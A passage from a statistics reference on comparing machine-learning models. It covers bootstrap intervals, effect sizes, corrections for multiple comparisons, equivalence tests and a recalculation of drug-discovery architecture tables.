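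Having many tasks doesn't fully fix the problem when each has few runs. Brilliantov and colleagues note that published results on their benchmark rarely use more than three runs per task. When the bootstrap resamples three runs within each task, its standard error is about 18% too small however many tasks there are, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference about 89% of the time.

Krishnamachari warns that percentile intervals become too narrow below about eight units and prefers the *t* interval there, if it is reasonable to assume normality. If it isn't, the only real solution is to do more runs.

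The way a paper prints the interval can also discard information. For scores with a hard ceiling, da Costa and Modenesi recommend the bootstrap because its interval, unlike a *t* interval, cannot go above the ceiling. But their tool reports the mean plus or minus half the interval's width. If nine runs score 1.00 and one scores 0.90, the percentile interval is 0.97 to 1.00. The tool would print 0.990 ± 0.015, which goes above 1. Printing both ends of the interval avoids this.

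### Correlated units

Like the sign test, the basic bootstrap treats units as independent. In the earlier example of 11 pairs of near-copies, redrawing single datasets gives an interval about 0.7 times as wide as it should be. Redrawing whole pairs corrects this.

The yeast interval above is also somewhat too narrow. Each of the 156 questions appears four times, once for each combination of model and excerpt size, but the bootstrap redraws the 624 predictions separately. If the four answers to a question were always all right or all wrong, the margin would be about ±6.7 points instead of ±3.3. The correct margin is between these two values. Utsha and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct for this correlation. Redrawing whole questions would have accounted for it.

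Measurements taken in sequence need a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive measurements. The blocks should be longer than the time over which the measurements stay correlated. Krishnamachari suggests doubling the block length and checking that the interval stays about the same.

### Overlapping intervals

Many tables print a separate interval for each model, so readers have to check whether the intervals overlap. Checking overlap is a poor substitute for an interval around the difference. If two models have independent scores with equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant at the 0.05 level. When the two intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006.

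In da Costa and Modenesi's main results table, a model counts as statistically indistinguishable from the best one if their intervals overlap. On their Ising-lattice task, where models predict missing links in a grid, GCN has an AUC of 0.676 ± 0.030 over ten runs, and its three rivals score 0.625 ± 0.031, 0.632 ± 0.021 and 0.628 ± 0.026. All three intervals overlap GCN's, so by that rule the four models are tied. But a *t* test comparing GCN with each rival, using the same printed numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.015 each time, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

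Overlap is even less informative when the models are tested on the same datasets. A model's accuracy might range from 60% to 95% across datasets while its lead over another model stays near one point on all of them. The two models' accuracy intervals would be wide and overlap almost completely, but the interval for the paired difference would be narrow.

Pairing by task narrows an interval only if the tasks vary between resamples. Brilliantov and colleagues credit their paired analysis with cancelling differences in task difficulty, but their separate intervals also hold the tasks fixed, so they already exclude those differences. Since the bootstrap redraws the two harnesses' runs independently, the interval for the gap should be about 1.4 times as wide as each separate one. It is still a better guide than checking whether the separate intervals overlap, which in effect requires the gap to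 exceed the sum of the two margins.

### Choosing an effect size

The bootstrap works with almost any statistic, so the researcher must choose which one to report. The table shows five choices for the running example and what happens to each if one extreme value becomes ten times larger or far worse. The trimmed mean leaves out the largest and smallest differences and averages the other nine.

| Effect size | The 11 differences | If +4.0 were +40 | If −1.2 were −40 |
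|---|---|---|---|
| Median difference | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| Mean difference | +0.61 | +3.88 | −2.92 |
| Standardised difference | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Win fraction | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Like the median, the trimmed mean ignores the large loss in the last column, but it varies more smoothly between resamples. The mean suits someone who will use the model on all the datasets and cares about the total, since a 40-point loss on one of them would matter a great deal. The win fraction ignores the size of a lead, so it counts GCN's leads of 0.216 and 0.013 over the second-best model on two of da Costa and Modenesi's tasks as one win each.

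The standardised difference, or Cohen's *d*, can be compared across scores in different units. Oddly, it falls here from 0.45 to 0.32 when B's biggest win becomes ten times bigger, because the outlier raises the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean.

Papers also divide by different standard deviations. da Costa and Modenesi, like Williams, use the standard deviation of the paired differences. Krishnamachari gives the version for two separate groups, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. If accuracy varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 15 points, that version would give 0.04 instead of 0.45. A table that reports Cohen's *d* should state which standard deviation was used.

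For quantities such as running time, a ratio is often easier to interpret. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) recommends reporting an interval for the ratio of mean running times, such as "4% ± 1.5% faster". It would call two systems different only if the whole interval lay more than 3% away from equality. The 4% ± 1.5% example would not meet this criterion, because its interval extends down to 2.5%.

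A similar choice arises when one architecture is trained many times on one dataset. Deep learning papers used to report the best run, and *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) explained why this is unfair. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. A laboratory that does twice as many runs therefore reports a better score, on average, for the same architecture.

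Their alternative is the expected best of *n* runs, with *n* the same for every model. If a developer picks the run with the best validation score (its score on data held back for such choices), the expected test score is

*μ* + *ρσ* × *b*ₙ,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the test scores, *ρ* is the correlation between validation and test scores, and *b*ₙ is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments *ρ* was almost zero, so picking the best validation run gained next to nothing. The expected best suits developers who train several models and deploy one. For those who can afford to train only once, the mean or median is the better summary.

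### Bestgen's case for intervals

Bestgen argues that researchers should report intervals for differences rather than rankings or significance tests. With enough data, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant, but the interval only narrows around the same true difference, so the gain still looks trivial.

The first of two case studies compares five systems that judge the sentiment of laptop reviews. BERT SPC, which builds on the language model BERT, beat the older MemNet by almost 0.05 in accuracy. The difference was significant, but the interval ran from 0.013 to 0.08. Bestgen considers BERT SPC potentially a substantial improvement but would welcome further tests on independent data, especially as MemNet has fewer parameters. Of two systems compared with TD LSTM, an older neural network, only one was significantly better, but the lower ends of the two intervals were almost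 the same.

The second study removed components from a system that rates the intensity of emotion in tweets. Bestgen repeated the evaluation 20 times with different random seeds. In three of the six comparisons, between three and seven of the 20 repetitions gave a significant result, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on the seed. The intervals supported a more consistent conclusion, because the difference in correlation was never above 0.018 and the lower end of the interval was never above 0.007.

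That is a good reason to look at size, but one interval does not replace the repeated runs. In the comparison that isolates the system's convolutional component, the estimated difference ranged from 0.006 to 0.018 depending on the seed. That range is about half as wide as a typical interval. Each interval came from resampling tweets, so it does not include the variation from retraining the model.

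Bestgen also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, arguing that the intervals express uncertainty about an estimate and are not tests. This is reasonable for a reader interested in one particular pair of systems. But five systems give ten intervals, and a reader who searches them for ones that exclude zero is running ten tests. If the systems are equally good, the chance of at least one false positive is then greater than 5%.

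## One baseline or all pairs: counting and correcting the comparisons

With *k* models, comparing every other model with one baseline takes *k* − 1 tests, and comparing all pairs takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2. For 15 models, that is 14 tests for the baseline and 105 for all pairs. Each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the two models are equally good. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in *m* tests would be 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is about 40% for ten tests.

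The set of tests is called the family, and the chance of at least one false positive in it is the family-wise error rate.

Tests in a comparison table are not independent. Every row of a baseline table subtracts the same baseline score, so if the baseline scores low by chance, every other model looks better. In an all-pairs table, the comparisons of A with B and of A with C share model A. If all models have equally noisy scores, two differences that share a model have a correlation of one half. Related architectures may also do well or badly on the same datasets.

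The table gives the chance of at least one false positive when all the models are equally good and the scores are normally distributed. It accounts for comparisons that share a model, but not for models with related architectures.

| Comparison | Tests | If the tests were independent | With shared models | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 new models with a baseline | 10 | 40% | 29% | 0.5 |
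| All pairs of 5 models | 10 | 40% | 29% | 0.5 |
| 14 new models with a baseline | 14 | 51% | 35% | 0.7 |
| All pairs of 15 models | 105 | 99.5% | 82% | 5.25 |

Sharing a baseline across comparisons makes a table less likely to contain any false positives but doesn't change their average number, so false positives tend to occur together. With ten new models and one baseline, tables with at least one false positive have 1.7 on average.

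### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction tests each of *m* comparisons at 0.05/*m* instead of 0.05. Multiplying each p-value by *m*, up to a maximum of 1, is equivalent and gives an adjusted p-value that readers can compare with 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With *m* tests at 0.05/*m* each, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 0.05, however the tests are related. The correction does not assume independence, though Demšar repeats a remark that it is weak because it does. Dependence between the tests only makes it stricter than it needs to be.

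Correcting for many comparisons greatly reduces power in a small table. With 22 datasets, an uncorrected sign test needs 17 wins to reach p < 0.05. Correcting for 14 comparisons raises that to 19 wins, and correcting for 105 raises it to 20. A model with a true win rate of 80% reaches those counts 73%, 33% and 15% of the time. With 11 datasets, even winning all 11 gives p = 0.00098, above the corrected threshold of 0.05/105 (about 0.00048), so no pair in the 15-model table could reach significance.

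With a Bonferroni correction, the number of test questions needed to detect a given gap grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 pairs of language models takes about 2.11 times as many questions as with no correction. The same formula gives a factor of 1.8 for 14 comparisons and 2.4 for 105.

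Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05. At the first p-value above its threshold, the analyst stops and treats that comparison and all the remaining ones as non-significant. Here are four comparisons:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
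|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.160 | 0.040 |

Bonferroni rejects two of the four null hypotheses and Holm rejects all four. If the third p-value were 0.030 instead of 0.020, Holm would stop there and would not reject the hypothesis with p = 0.040 either.

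Holm's procedure relaxes the thresholds but still keeps the chance of any wrong rejection at or below 5%. Suppose the two models are equally good in *t* of the *m* pairs. Before the procedure wrongly rejects the first of these pairs, it can have rejected only the other *m* − *t*, so its threshold at that point is at most 0.05/*t*. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of their *t* p-values falls below 0.05/*t* is at most 5%.

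This argument doesn't assume independent p-values either. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, uses Holm because all its comparisons run on the same 142 datasets, so they aren't independent. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) also notes that Holm is valid under any dependence between the p-values.

Bonferroni is still useful because it converts easily into intervals. For 14 comparisons, each interval needs 99.64% coverage for all 14 to contain their true values at once at least 95% of the time. In the running example of 11 datasets, the sign-test interval for the median difference would have to cover the whole range of the data, from −1.2 to +4.0.

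### Procedures for one baseline and for all pairs

Dunnett's test compares several models with one control, and Tukey's test compares all pairs. Both divide the difference between two models' average scores by its standard error, as a *t* test does, but set a higher bar. They calculate that bar from the correlations that shared models create, which Bonferroni ignores. For five models and plenty of data, the required differences are:

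| Procedure | Comparisons | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | any | 1.96 |
| Dunnett | 4 with the baseline | 2.44 |
| Bonferroni | 4 with the baseline | 2.50 |
| Tukey | all 10 pairs | 2.73 |
| Bonferroni | all 10 pairs | 2.81 |

Dunnett and Tukey improve on Bonferroni only slightly. The choice between a baseline and all pairs matters more.

Both tests keep the family-wise error rate at 5% if the scores are normal and the differences between each pair of models have the same variance. Demšar doubts the second condition because some learning algorithms react more strongly than others to a change of dataset. The baseline also has to be the same throughout. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, point out that repeating the analysis with a different baseline each time can fail to control the error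 rate. That procedure compares all pairs but corrects only for comparisons with one baseline.

The hypotheses in an all-pairs comparison constrain one another, and Holm's procedure doesn't use this. With three models, if A and B differ, C cannot equal both of them, so at most one of the other two equalities can be true. After the first rejection, Shaffer's procedure therefore tests both remaining hypotheses at 0.05, where Holm's would test the next one at 0.025. Bergmann and Hommel's procedure goes further and checks every set of equalities that could hold at the same time. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of models, reaching 21,146 for nine models, and so does the computation.

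García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 datasets, which gives ten pairs. Four differences were significant with a single-step correction for ten comparisons, five with Holm, six with Shaffer and eight with Bergmann–Hommel. For naive Bayes against the rule learner CN2, the raw p-value was 0.025, and the adjusted values, in the same order, were 0.247, 0.074, 0.074 and 0.038. All four corrections control the same error rate, so the extra findings come from better use of the data.

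An analyst can turn the significant pairs into a range of possible ranks for each model, as *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) does with Holm's procedure. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. Holm's procedure finds five significant differences in García and Herrera's data, which place the decision tree C4.5 between ranks 1 and 3, naive Bayes and CN2 between 1 and 4, the nearest-neighbour classifier between 2 and 4, and the kernel classifier fifth. A list sorted by average score would not show this uncertainty in the ranks.

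### Average ranks and the critical difference

The Friedman test ranks the models on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks, which avoids averaging scores from unlike datasets. It then tests whether the average ranks differ more than they would if the models were ranked at random on every dataset. A significant result shows that some models differ but not which ones.

The Nemenyi test is the usual next step. It declares two models different if their average ranks differ by at least the critical difference,

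CD = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)),

where *N* is the number of datasets. The square root is the standard error. When the ranks are shuffled at random, the difference between two models' ranks on one dataset has a variance of *k*(*k* + 1)/6, and averaging over *N* datasets divides that by *N*. The multiplier *q* is Tukey's bar, 2.728 for five models. With 22 datasets, the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/132), or 1.30 ranks.

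Demšar's example has four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The plain version has an average rank of 3.14. Tuning the minimum leaf size (the number of examples in a leaf) gives 2.00, tuning the pruning level gives 2.89, and tuning both gives 1.96. The Friedman test is significant at 0.05, but what follows depends on the design:

- With all pairs, the critical difference is 1.25. The largest gap is 1.18, so the Nemenyi test finds no differences.
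- With plain C4.5 as the baseline, a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons lowers the critical difference to 1.16. Tuning both settings is then a significant improvement.
- With the same baseline and Holm's procedure, the p-values are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Tuning the leaf size alone is also significant.

Comparing with plain C4.5 is legitimate if the researcher set out to learn whether tuning helps, but not if they chose that design after the all-pairs analysis had failed.

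The critical difference can fail to separate two models even when one always beats the other. Suppose one of the five models ranks directly ahead of another on all 22 datasets. Its average rank is better by only 1.0, less than the critical difference of 1.30, so the Nemenyi test doesn't separate them. A sign test on the same 22 wins gives a p-value below one in a million. The gap in average rank also depends on how many other models fall between the two, so the result for a pair can change when other models are added to or removed from the table, as *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) shows.

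For this reason, *Weighted Sampling for Combined Model Selection and Hyperparameter Tuning* (Sarigiannis, Parnell and Pozidis, 2019) recommends a Friedman test followed by Wilcoxon tests on the pairs, with a correction. That seems the better default for all-pairs tables, because the other models in the table affect a pair's p-value only through the correction.

### Limiting the share of false findings

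Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% may be too strict for someone screening 105 pairs for differences to follow up. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. It finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and rejects the hypotheses with the *i* smallest p-values. For García and Herrera's ten pairs, it rejects eight hypotheses, the same number as Bergmann–Hommel, and needs far less computation.

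The guarantee is weaker, though, because a researcher who declares 40 of the 105 pairs different should expect up to about two of those differences to be false. Demšar considers the method less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because the researcher must decide what false discovery rate is acceptable. The standard proof also covers only independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. All-pairs tests don't strictly meet either condition, because a lucky score for B raises the difference B − C and lowers A − B.

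*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven approaches in simulated evaluations of 3 to 20 models, all scored on the same test items. The table shows results for six of the approaches on continuous scores, averaged across the different numbers of models and items.

| Procedure | Family-wise error rate | Power to single out the best model |
|---|---|---|
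| Nemenyi | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| Bonferroni | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Romano–Wolf resamples the test items to estimate how strongly the comparisons depend on each other, then steps through the comparisons as Holm does. Bonferroni and Holm become stricter than necessary as models are added, and Holm's error rate fell from 4.2% with three models to 2.3% with 20. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. The methods had similar power except for Nemenyi, which had only 7.8% on pass/fail scores, against 21.9% for Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg limits false positives as tightly as its error rate suggests only when all the models are equal.

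### What a baseline table leaves out

Suppose a table compares models A and B with a baseline, and A beats it with p = 0.005 while B beats it with p = 0.2. It doesn't follow that A is better than B, as Gelman and Stern (2006) argue in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) works through these two p-values. They correspond to differences of 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors, which are 1.53 apart. If they came from two separate experiments of the same precision, the standard error of the gap would be √2 times as large, so the gap would be only 1.08 standard errors. In a baseline table, the baseline's noise cancels when one row is subtracted from the other. If all three models are equally noisy, A is ahead of B by the full 1.53 standard errors, which is still not significant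 (p = 0.13).

The printed statistics may put A and B in the wrong order. Suppose A beats the baseline by 1, 5 and 6 points on three datasets and B beats it by 2, 4 and 7. A has the larger median difference, 5 against 4, yet B beats A on two of the three datasets. Win fractions can be even more misleading. If A beats the baseline on 18 of 22 datasets and B on 14, B could still beat A on as many as 18. Comparing A and B directly requires their scores on each dataset, and subtracting one set from the other takes seconds if the paper provides them.

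A weak baseline makes every method compared with it look better. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns against comparing a carefully tuned model with one left at its default settings. In Demšar's data, tuning the leaf size raised C4.5's AUC by 0.016 on average. A new method that beats plain C4.5 by an average of 0.020 would therefore beat the tuned version by only 0.004. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix this, because the lead over the untuned baseline is real.

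Noise in the baseline's score also shifts all the rows in the same direction. Suppose ten new models and a baseline are all equally good. Each of the 11 is equally likely to have the worst average score, so all ten new models beat the baseline in one table out of 11. If the ten comparisons were independent, that would happen in one table out of 1,024. Ten leads over one baseline are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent leads.

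When training runs are the unit of replication, researchers can reduce this problem by running the baseline more often. If the total number of runs is fixed and the models are equally noisy, comparisons with the baseline are most precise when it gets √*m* times as many runs as each of the *m* new models, or three times as many for nine new models.

### Picking the best model

When ten models are equally good, the one with the highest score tends to look better than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate as the standard error of a score times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal values, where *N* is the number of models. That is 1.54 standard errors for ten models and 1.74 for 15. Bajgar and colleagues used the same 1.54 for the best of ten training runs.

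The overestimate is smaller when the models really differ. If a share λ of the variation in scores reflects true quality, the overestimate is √(1 − λ) times what it would be if the models were equally good. With λ = 0.75, the best of ten is overestimated by 0.77 standard errors, which is still a problem when its lead is smaller than that.

Correcting the p-values with Holm's or Dunnett's method can support the conclusion that the top model probably beats the baseline, but it doesn't correct the printed difference. That difference is still too large on average because the reader picked the row with the largest one.

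Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use a bootstrap to estimate how much the winner's score is overstated. They draw a sample of about 268 of the 500 test questions, rank all the models on it, and compare the winner's score on the sample with the same model's score on the full set. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the excess, and scale it down to the full number of questions. The samples are smaller than the full set because the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when the leading models are nearly tied.

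On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. Correcting for an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points lowers their score to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were under 0.9 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

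Testing the winner on new datasets that nobody used to pick it also removes the bias, and is simpler. Lones points out that even if every research group uses a public test set only once, the field as a whole uses it many times, so the best published model may just be the one that happens to fit that test set.

### When a difference is too small to matter

Because a non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal, a researcher who wants to claim equality needs a practical margin and an equivalence test.

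The usual method for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The null hypothesis is that models A and B differ by at least the margin, in either direction. One test tries to rule out that B is worse than A by at least that much, and the other that B is better by at least that much. If both succeed at the 0.05 level, the researcher can call the models practically equivalent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that for *t* tests this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error.

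In the running example, a sign test in each direction checks for equivalence within a margin of one percentage point. Ten of the 11 differences are above −1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.006, and nine are below +1, which gives 0.033. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the median difference passes as equivalent to zero within one point. The mean difference does not pass, because its 90% *t* interval, from about −0.12 to +1.34, extends above +1. Neither would pass with a margin of half a point.

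Showing that two methods are equivalent usually takes more data than researchers collect. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment that trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The methods' average AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but a TOST equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. With two runs per method, the chance of demonstrating equivalence was about 3%. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would require about 12 runs each.

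An equivalence test can also show that a statistically significant difference is negligible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how language models' safety scores change when software adds extra reasoning steps or splits a task among several agents. It set a margin of two percentage points, which it treated as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. One of these setups, ReAct, changed scores significantly (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction), but the change was equivalent to zero within that margin.

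Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval. In the running example, 0.9 points would be just wide enough for the median's interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins found after the fact but treats them only as a limit on how large the effect could be. In one of its experiments, the smallest margin that contained the interval was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

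A single equivalence claim needs no correction for its two one-sided tests, because both must succeed. However, a researcher who searches 105 pairs for equivalent ones can find false equivalences just as easily as false differences, so multiple equivalence claims need a Bonferroni or Holm correction, applied in the same way as for differences.

### Choosing the family

All these corrections depend on which comparisons belong to the family. In the Holm example above, all four comparisons were significant. If the researcher had run six more tests, all with p-values above 0.05, the second threshold would be 0.0056 instead of 0.0167, and only the comparison with p = 0.001 would remain significant. A researcher who defines the family after seeing the results can therefore gain three significant results by leaving out the six nonsignificant tests.

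Defining the family in advance removes that temptation. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), which tests a model that describes time series in words, names as its primary family the ten comparisons between its own model and ten others on data with several variables. All ten are significant after Holm's correction. The paper reports the overall and single-variable results as secondary, with uncorrected intervals, so readers can see which claims have the family-wise guarantee.

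Some researchers oppose correction altogether. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that correction reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. He also rejects the idea behind it, that chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, an article in the BMJ, objects that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran, and that Bonferroni tests whether all the null hypotheses are true at once, which is rarely of interest. It recommends describing which tests the researcher ran and why.

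Frane answers the last objection by pointing out that Bonferroni and similar methods still limit the chance of any false positive when some null hypotheses are false, so they support a conclusion about each comparison separately.

Rothman's point about chance is also weaker for model comparison tables than for medicine, because many tables compare small variants of one architecture, and most of these variants may well perform almost identically. The objection about other tests is stronger. If a paper tests whether a new model beats its predecessor, and separately whether a cheaper training method works as well, neither answer should depend on the other. It is reasonable to leave a few planned comparisons like these uncorrected, provided the paper reports all of them.

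That defence doesn't apply to a reader who scans the table for its largest gap, or to an author who puts the best of 14 rows in the abstract. Both are searching the whole table, so the correction should cover all of it. García and Herrera recommend printing adjusted p-values, and printing the raw ones next to them would serve both kinds of reader. Readers can't redo the correction for a different family of comparisons from asterisks alone.

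## Architecture tables from drug discovery, recalculated

Three drug-discovery papers from 2015 and 2016, whose coauthors include Steven Kearnes and Vijay Pande, developed the practice of reporting a median difference together with an interval for the win fraction. Their tables give enough information for a reader to work out the number of wins behind most of the intervals and redo the tests.

All three papers are about virtual screening, in which a model ranks a library of compounds so that chemists can test the most promising ones first. Most of the models take a molecule's fingerprint as input, which is a fixed-length list that records which chemical fragments the molecule contains. A single-task network is trained on one dataset, while a multitask network is trained on many at once, with shared hidden layers and a separate output for each dataset.

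### How the format developed

Ramsundar, Kearnes and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery*, trained models on 259 public datasets with nearly 40 million measurements. They scored each model by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of active compounds a model finds against the share of inactive ones it wrongly flags, as the cutoff for calling a compound active loosens. The AUC equals the chance that the model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one.

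The main table in "Massively Multitask Networks for Drug Discovery" compares six alternatives with a multitask network that has hidden layers of 2,000 and 100 units. Each row gives a model's median AUC on three groups of datasets, 157 in all, and a Wilson interval for the fraction of datasets on which it beats that network. The table omits a fourth group of 102 datasets because every model in the table had a median AUC of at least 0.99 there. Logistic regression's interval, (0.04, 0.13), corresponds to 12 wins. One row is a hypothetical model that takes whichever of four single-task models scored best on each dataset, and it beats the multitask network on only 27 datasets.

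The table doesn't report the typical size of a difference, so a reader can only subtract medians, such as 0.873 and 0.824 on the largest group. An appendix adds p-values from a paired *t* test for 12 more networks. The *t* test and the sign test disagree at the 0.05 level for one of them, a version of the best network with a higher learning rate and fewer training steps. Its *t*-test p-value is 0.027, but its win-fraction interval, (0.35, 0.50), corresponds to 66 or 67 wins out of 157, for which the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 or 0.08.

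The single interval also pools different kinds of datasets. Of the 157, 128 come from one public database, so the win fraction mostly describes that group. Separate intervals in the appendix show that random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, lost to the best network on all 17 datasets of one group but won on 4 of the 12 in another. The appendix also misprints logistic regression's interval on the largest group as [.3, .11], presumably for [.03, .11].

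Ramsundar and colleagues checked one source of dependence. Some of their datasets measure activity against the same biological target, so they ran the sign test separately for datasets with duplicated targets and for the rest. Single-task networks rarely beat multitask ones, with sign-test intervals of (0.04, 0.24) for the datasets with duplicated targets and (0.06, 0.17) for the rest.

Two papers in 2016 added the missing column for effect size. *Molecular Graph Convolutions* (Kearnes, McCloskey and colleagues, 2016) prints the median difference in AUC from a baseline network next to the Wilson interval and describes it as a measure of effect size. Kearnes and colleagues' study of Vertex data prints the same two statistics for all pairs of architectures, not only for comparisons with a baseline.

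### Thirty pairs of architectures

The Vertex study compares five architectures, written as lists of hidden-layer sizes: (1000), (4000), (2000, 100), (2000, 1000) and (4000, 2000, 1000, 1000). The researchers trained each one in three ways: as single-task networks, as a multitask network that weights every dataset equally, and as a task-weighted multitask network that gives small datasets more weight. Five architectures make ten pairs, so the three training schemes give 30 pairwise comparisons. The test compounds in each dataset came from roughly the latest fifth of the experiments.

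An appendix table gives a median difference and a Wilson interval for each pair, but no win counts or p-values. The win counts and p-values below were recalculated for this reference. With 22 datasets, each win count gives a different interval, so (0.52, 0.87) corresponds to 16 wins and (0.13, 0.48) to six. The interval (0.28, 0.68) fits no count out of 22 but matches 10 wins out of 21, so those two networks must have tied on one dataset.

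Ten of the 30 intervals exclude one half. The table's last column shows results from a second experiment on the same multitask pairs, described in the next subsection.

| Training | Ahead | Behind | Wins–losses | Median difference | Exact p | With a common cutoff date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | (4000) | (1000) | 18–4 | 0.006 | 0.0043 | – |
| Single-task | (4000) | (2000, 100) | 16–6 | 0.006 | 0.052 | – |
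| Single-task | (4000) | four-layer | 16–6 | 0.011 | 0.052 | – |
| Equal weights | (2000, 1000) | (1000) | 16–6 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 14–8, 0.004 |
| Equal weights | (2000, 1000) | (2000, 100) | 16–6 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 14–8, 0.006 |
| Equal weights | four-layer | (2000, 100) | 16–6 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 17–5, 0.007 |
| Task-weighted | (1000) | (2000, 100) | 16–6 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 15–7, 0.006 |
| Task-weighted | (2000, 1000) | (1000) | 16–6 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 13–9, 0.003 |
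| Task-weighted | (2000, 1000) | (2000, 100) | 17–5 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 16–6, 0.015 |
| Task-weighted | four-layer | (2000, 100) | 17–5 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 15–7, 0.016 |

Seven of the ten have 16 wins, where the Wilson interval excludes one half but the exact p-value is just above 0.05. Only three pairs pass the exact test before any correction.

None of them remains significant after Holm's correction over all 30 pairs. The smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. That takes 19 wins, and the best pair has 18. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also finds no significant pairs.

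The result changes if the ten single-task pairs are a family of their own. The threshold is then 0.005, and (4000) beats (1000) with an adjusted p-value of 0.043. The median difference is only 0.006, so the wider network typically ranks about six more active–inactive pairs correctly in every thousand. However, treating each training scheme as a separate family can raise the chance of a false positive somewhere in the three families to nearly 15%.

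Some of the differences between the five architectures are probably real. If all five performed equally well, about 1.6 of the 30 intervals would exclude one half on average, but ten do. Ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparisons that share a network tend to produce false positives together. The corrected test has little power with only 22 datasets, so its results don't show that the architectures perform equally well.

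The (2000, 100) architecture is the loser in six of the ten rows. Across all three training schemes, it lost more datasets than it won in 11 of its 12 comparisons with other architectures. Ramsundar and colleagues had found this shape best. They chose a narrow last layer to limit the number of parameters for each dataset, because many of their datasets had very few active compounds. The Vertex datasets have at least 215 actives each and usually far more, so the narrow layer may do more harm than good there.

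Kearnes and colleagues included both (2000, 100) and (2000, 1000) to see how the size of the last layer matters. If they had declared that comparison their primary family, it would have contained three tests, one for each training scheme. The p-values are 0.83, 0.052 and 0.017, and the smallest becomes 0.051 after Holm's correction. This is just above the 0.05 threshold, but a planned family of three comes much closer to a significant result than an unplanned family of 30.

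### The same pairs under other data splits

The Vertex researchers reran the comparisons with the data divided differently, which is a rough test of whether the ten differences hold up. In the main experiment, each dataset had its own cutoff date between training and test compounds. A multitask network could therefore train on measurements from one dataset that were made later than another dataset's test compounds, information that chemists would not have had at the time. In the second experiment, they trained a separate multitask network for each dataset and applied that dataset's cutoff date to all the others.

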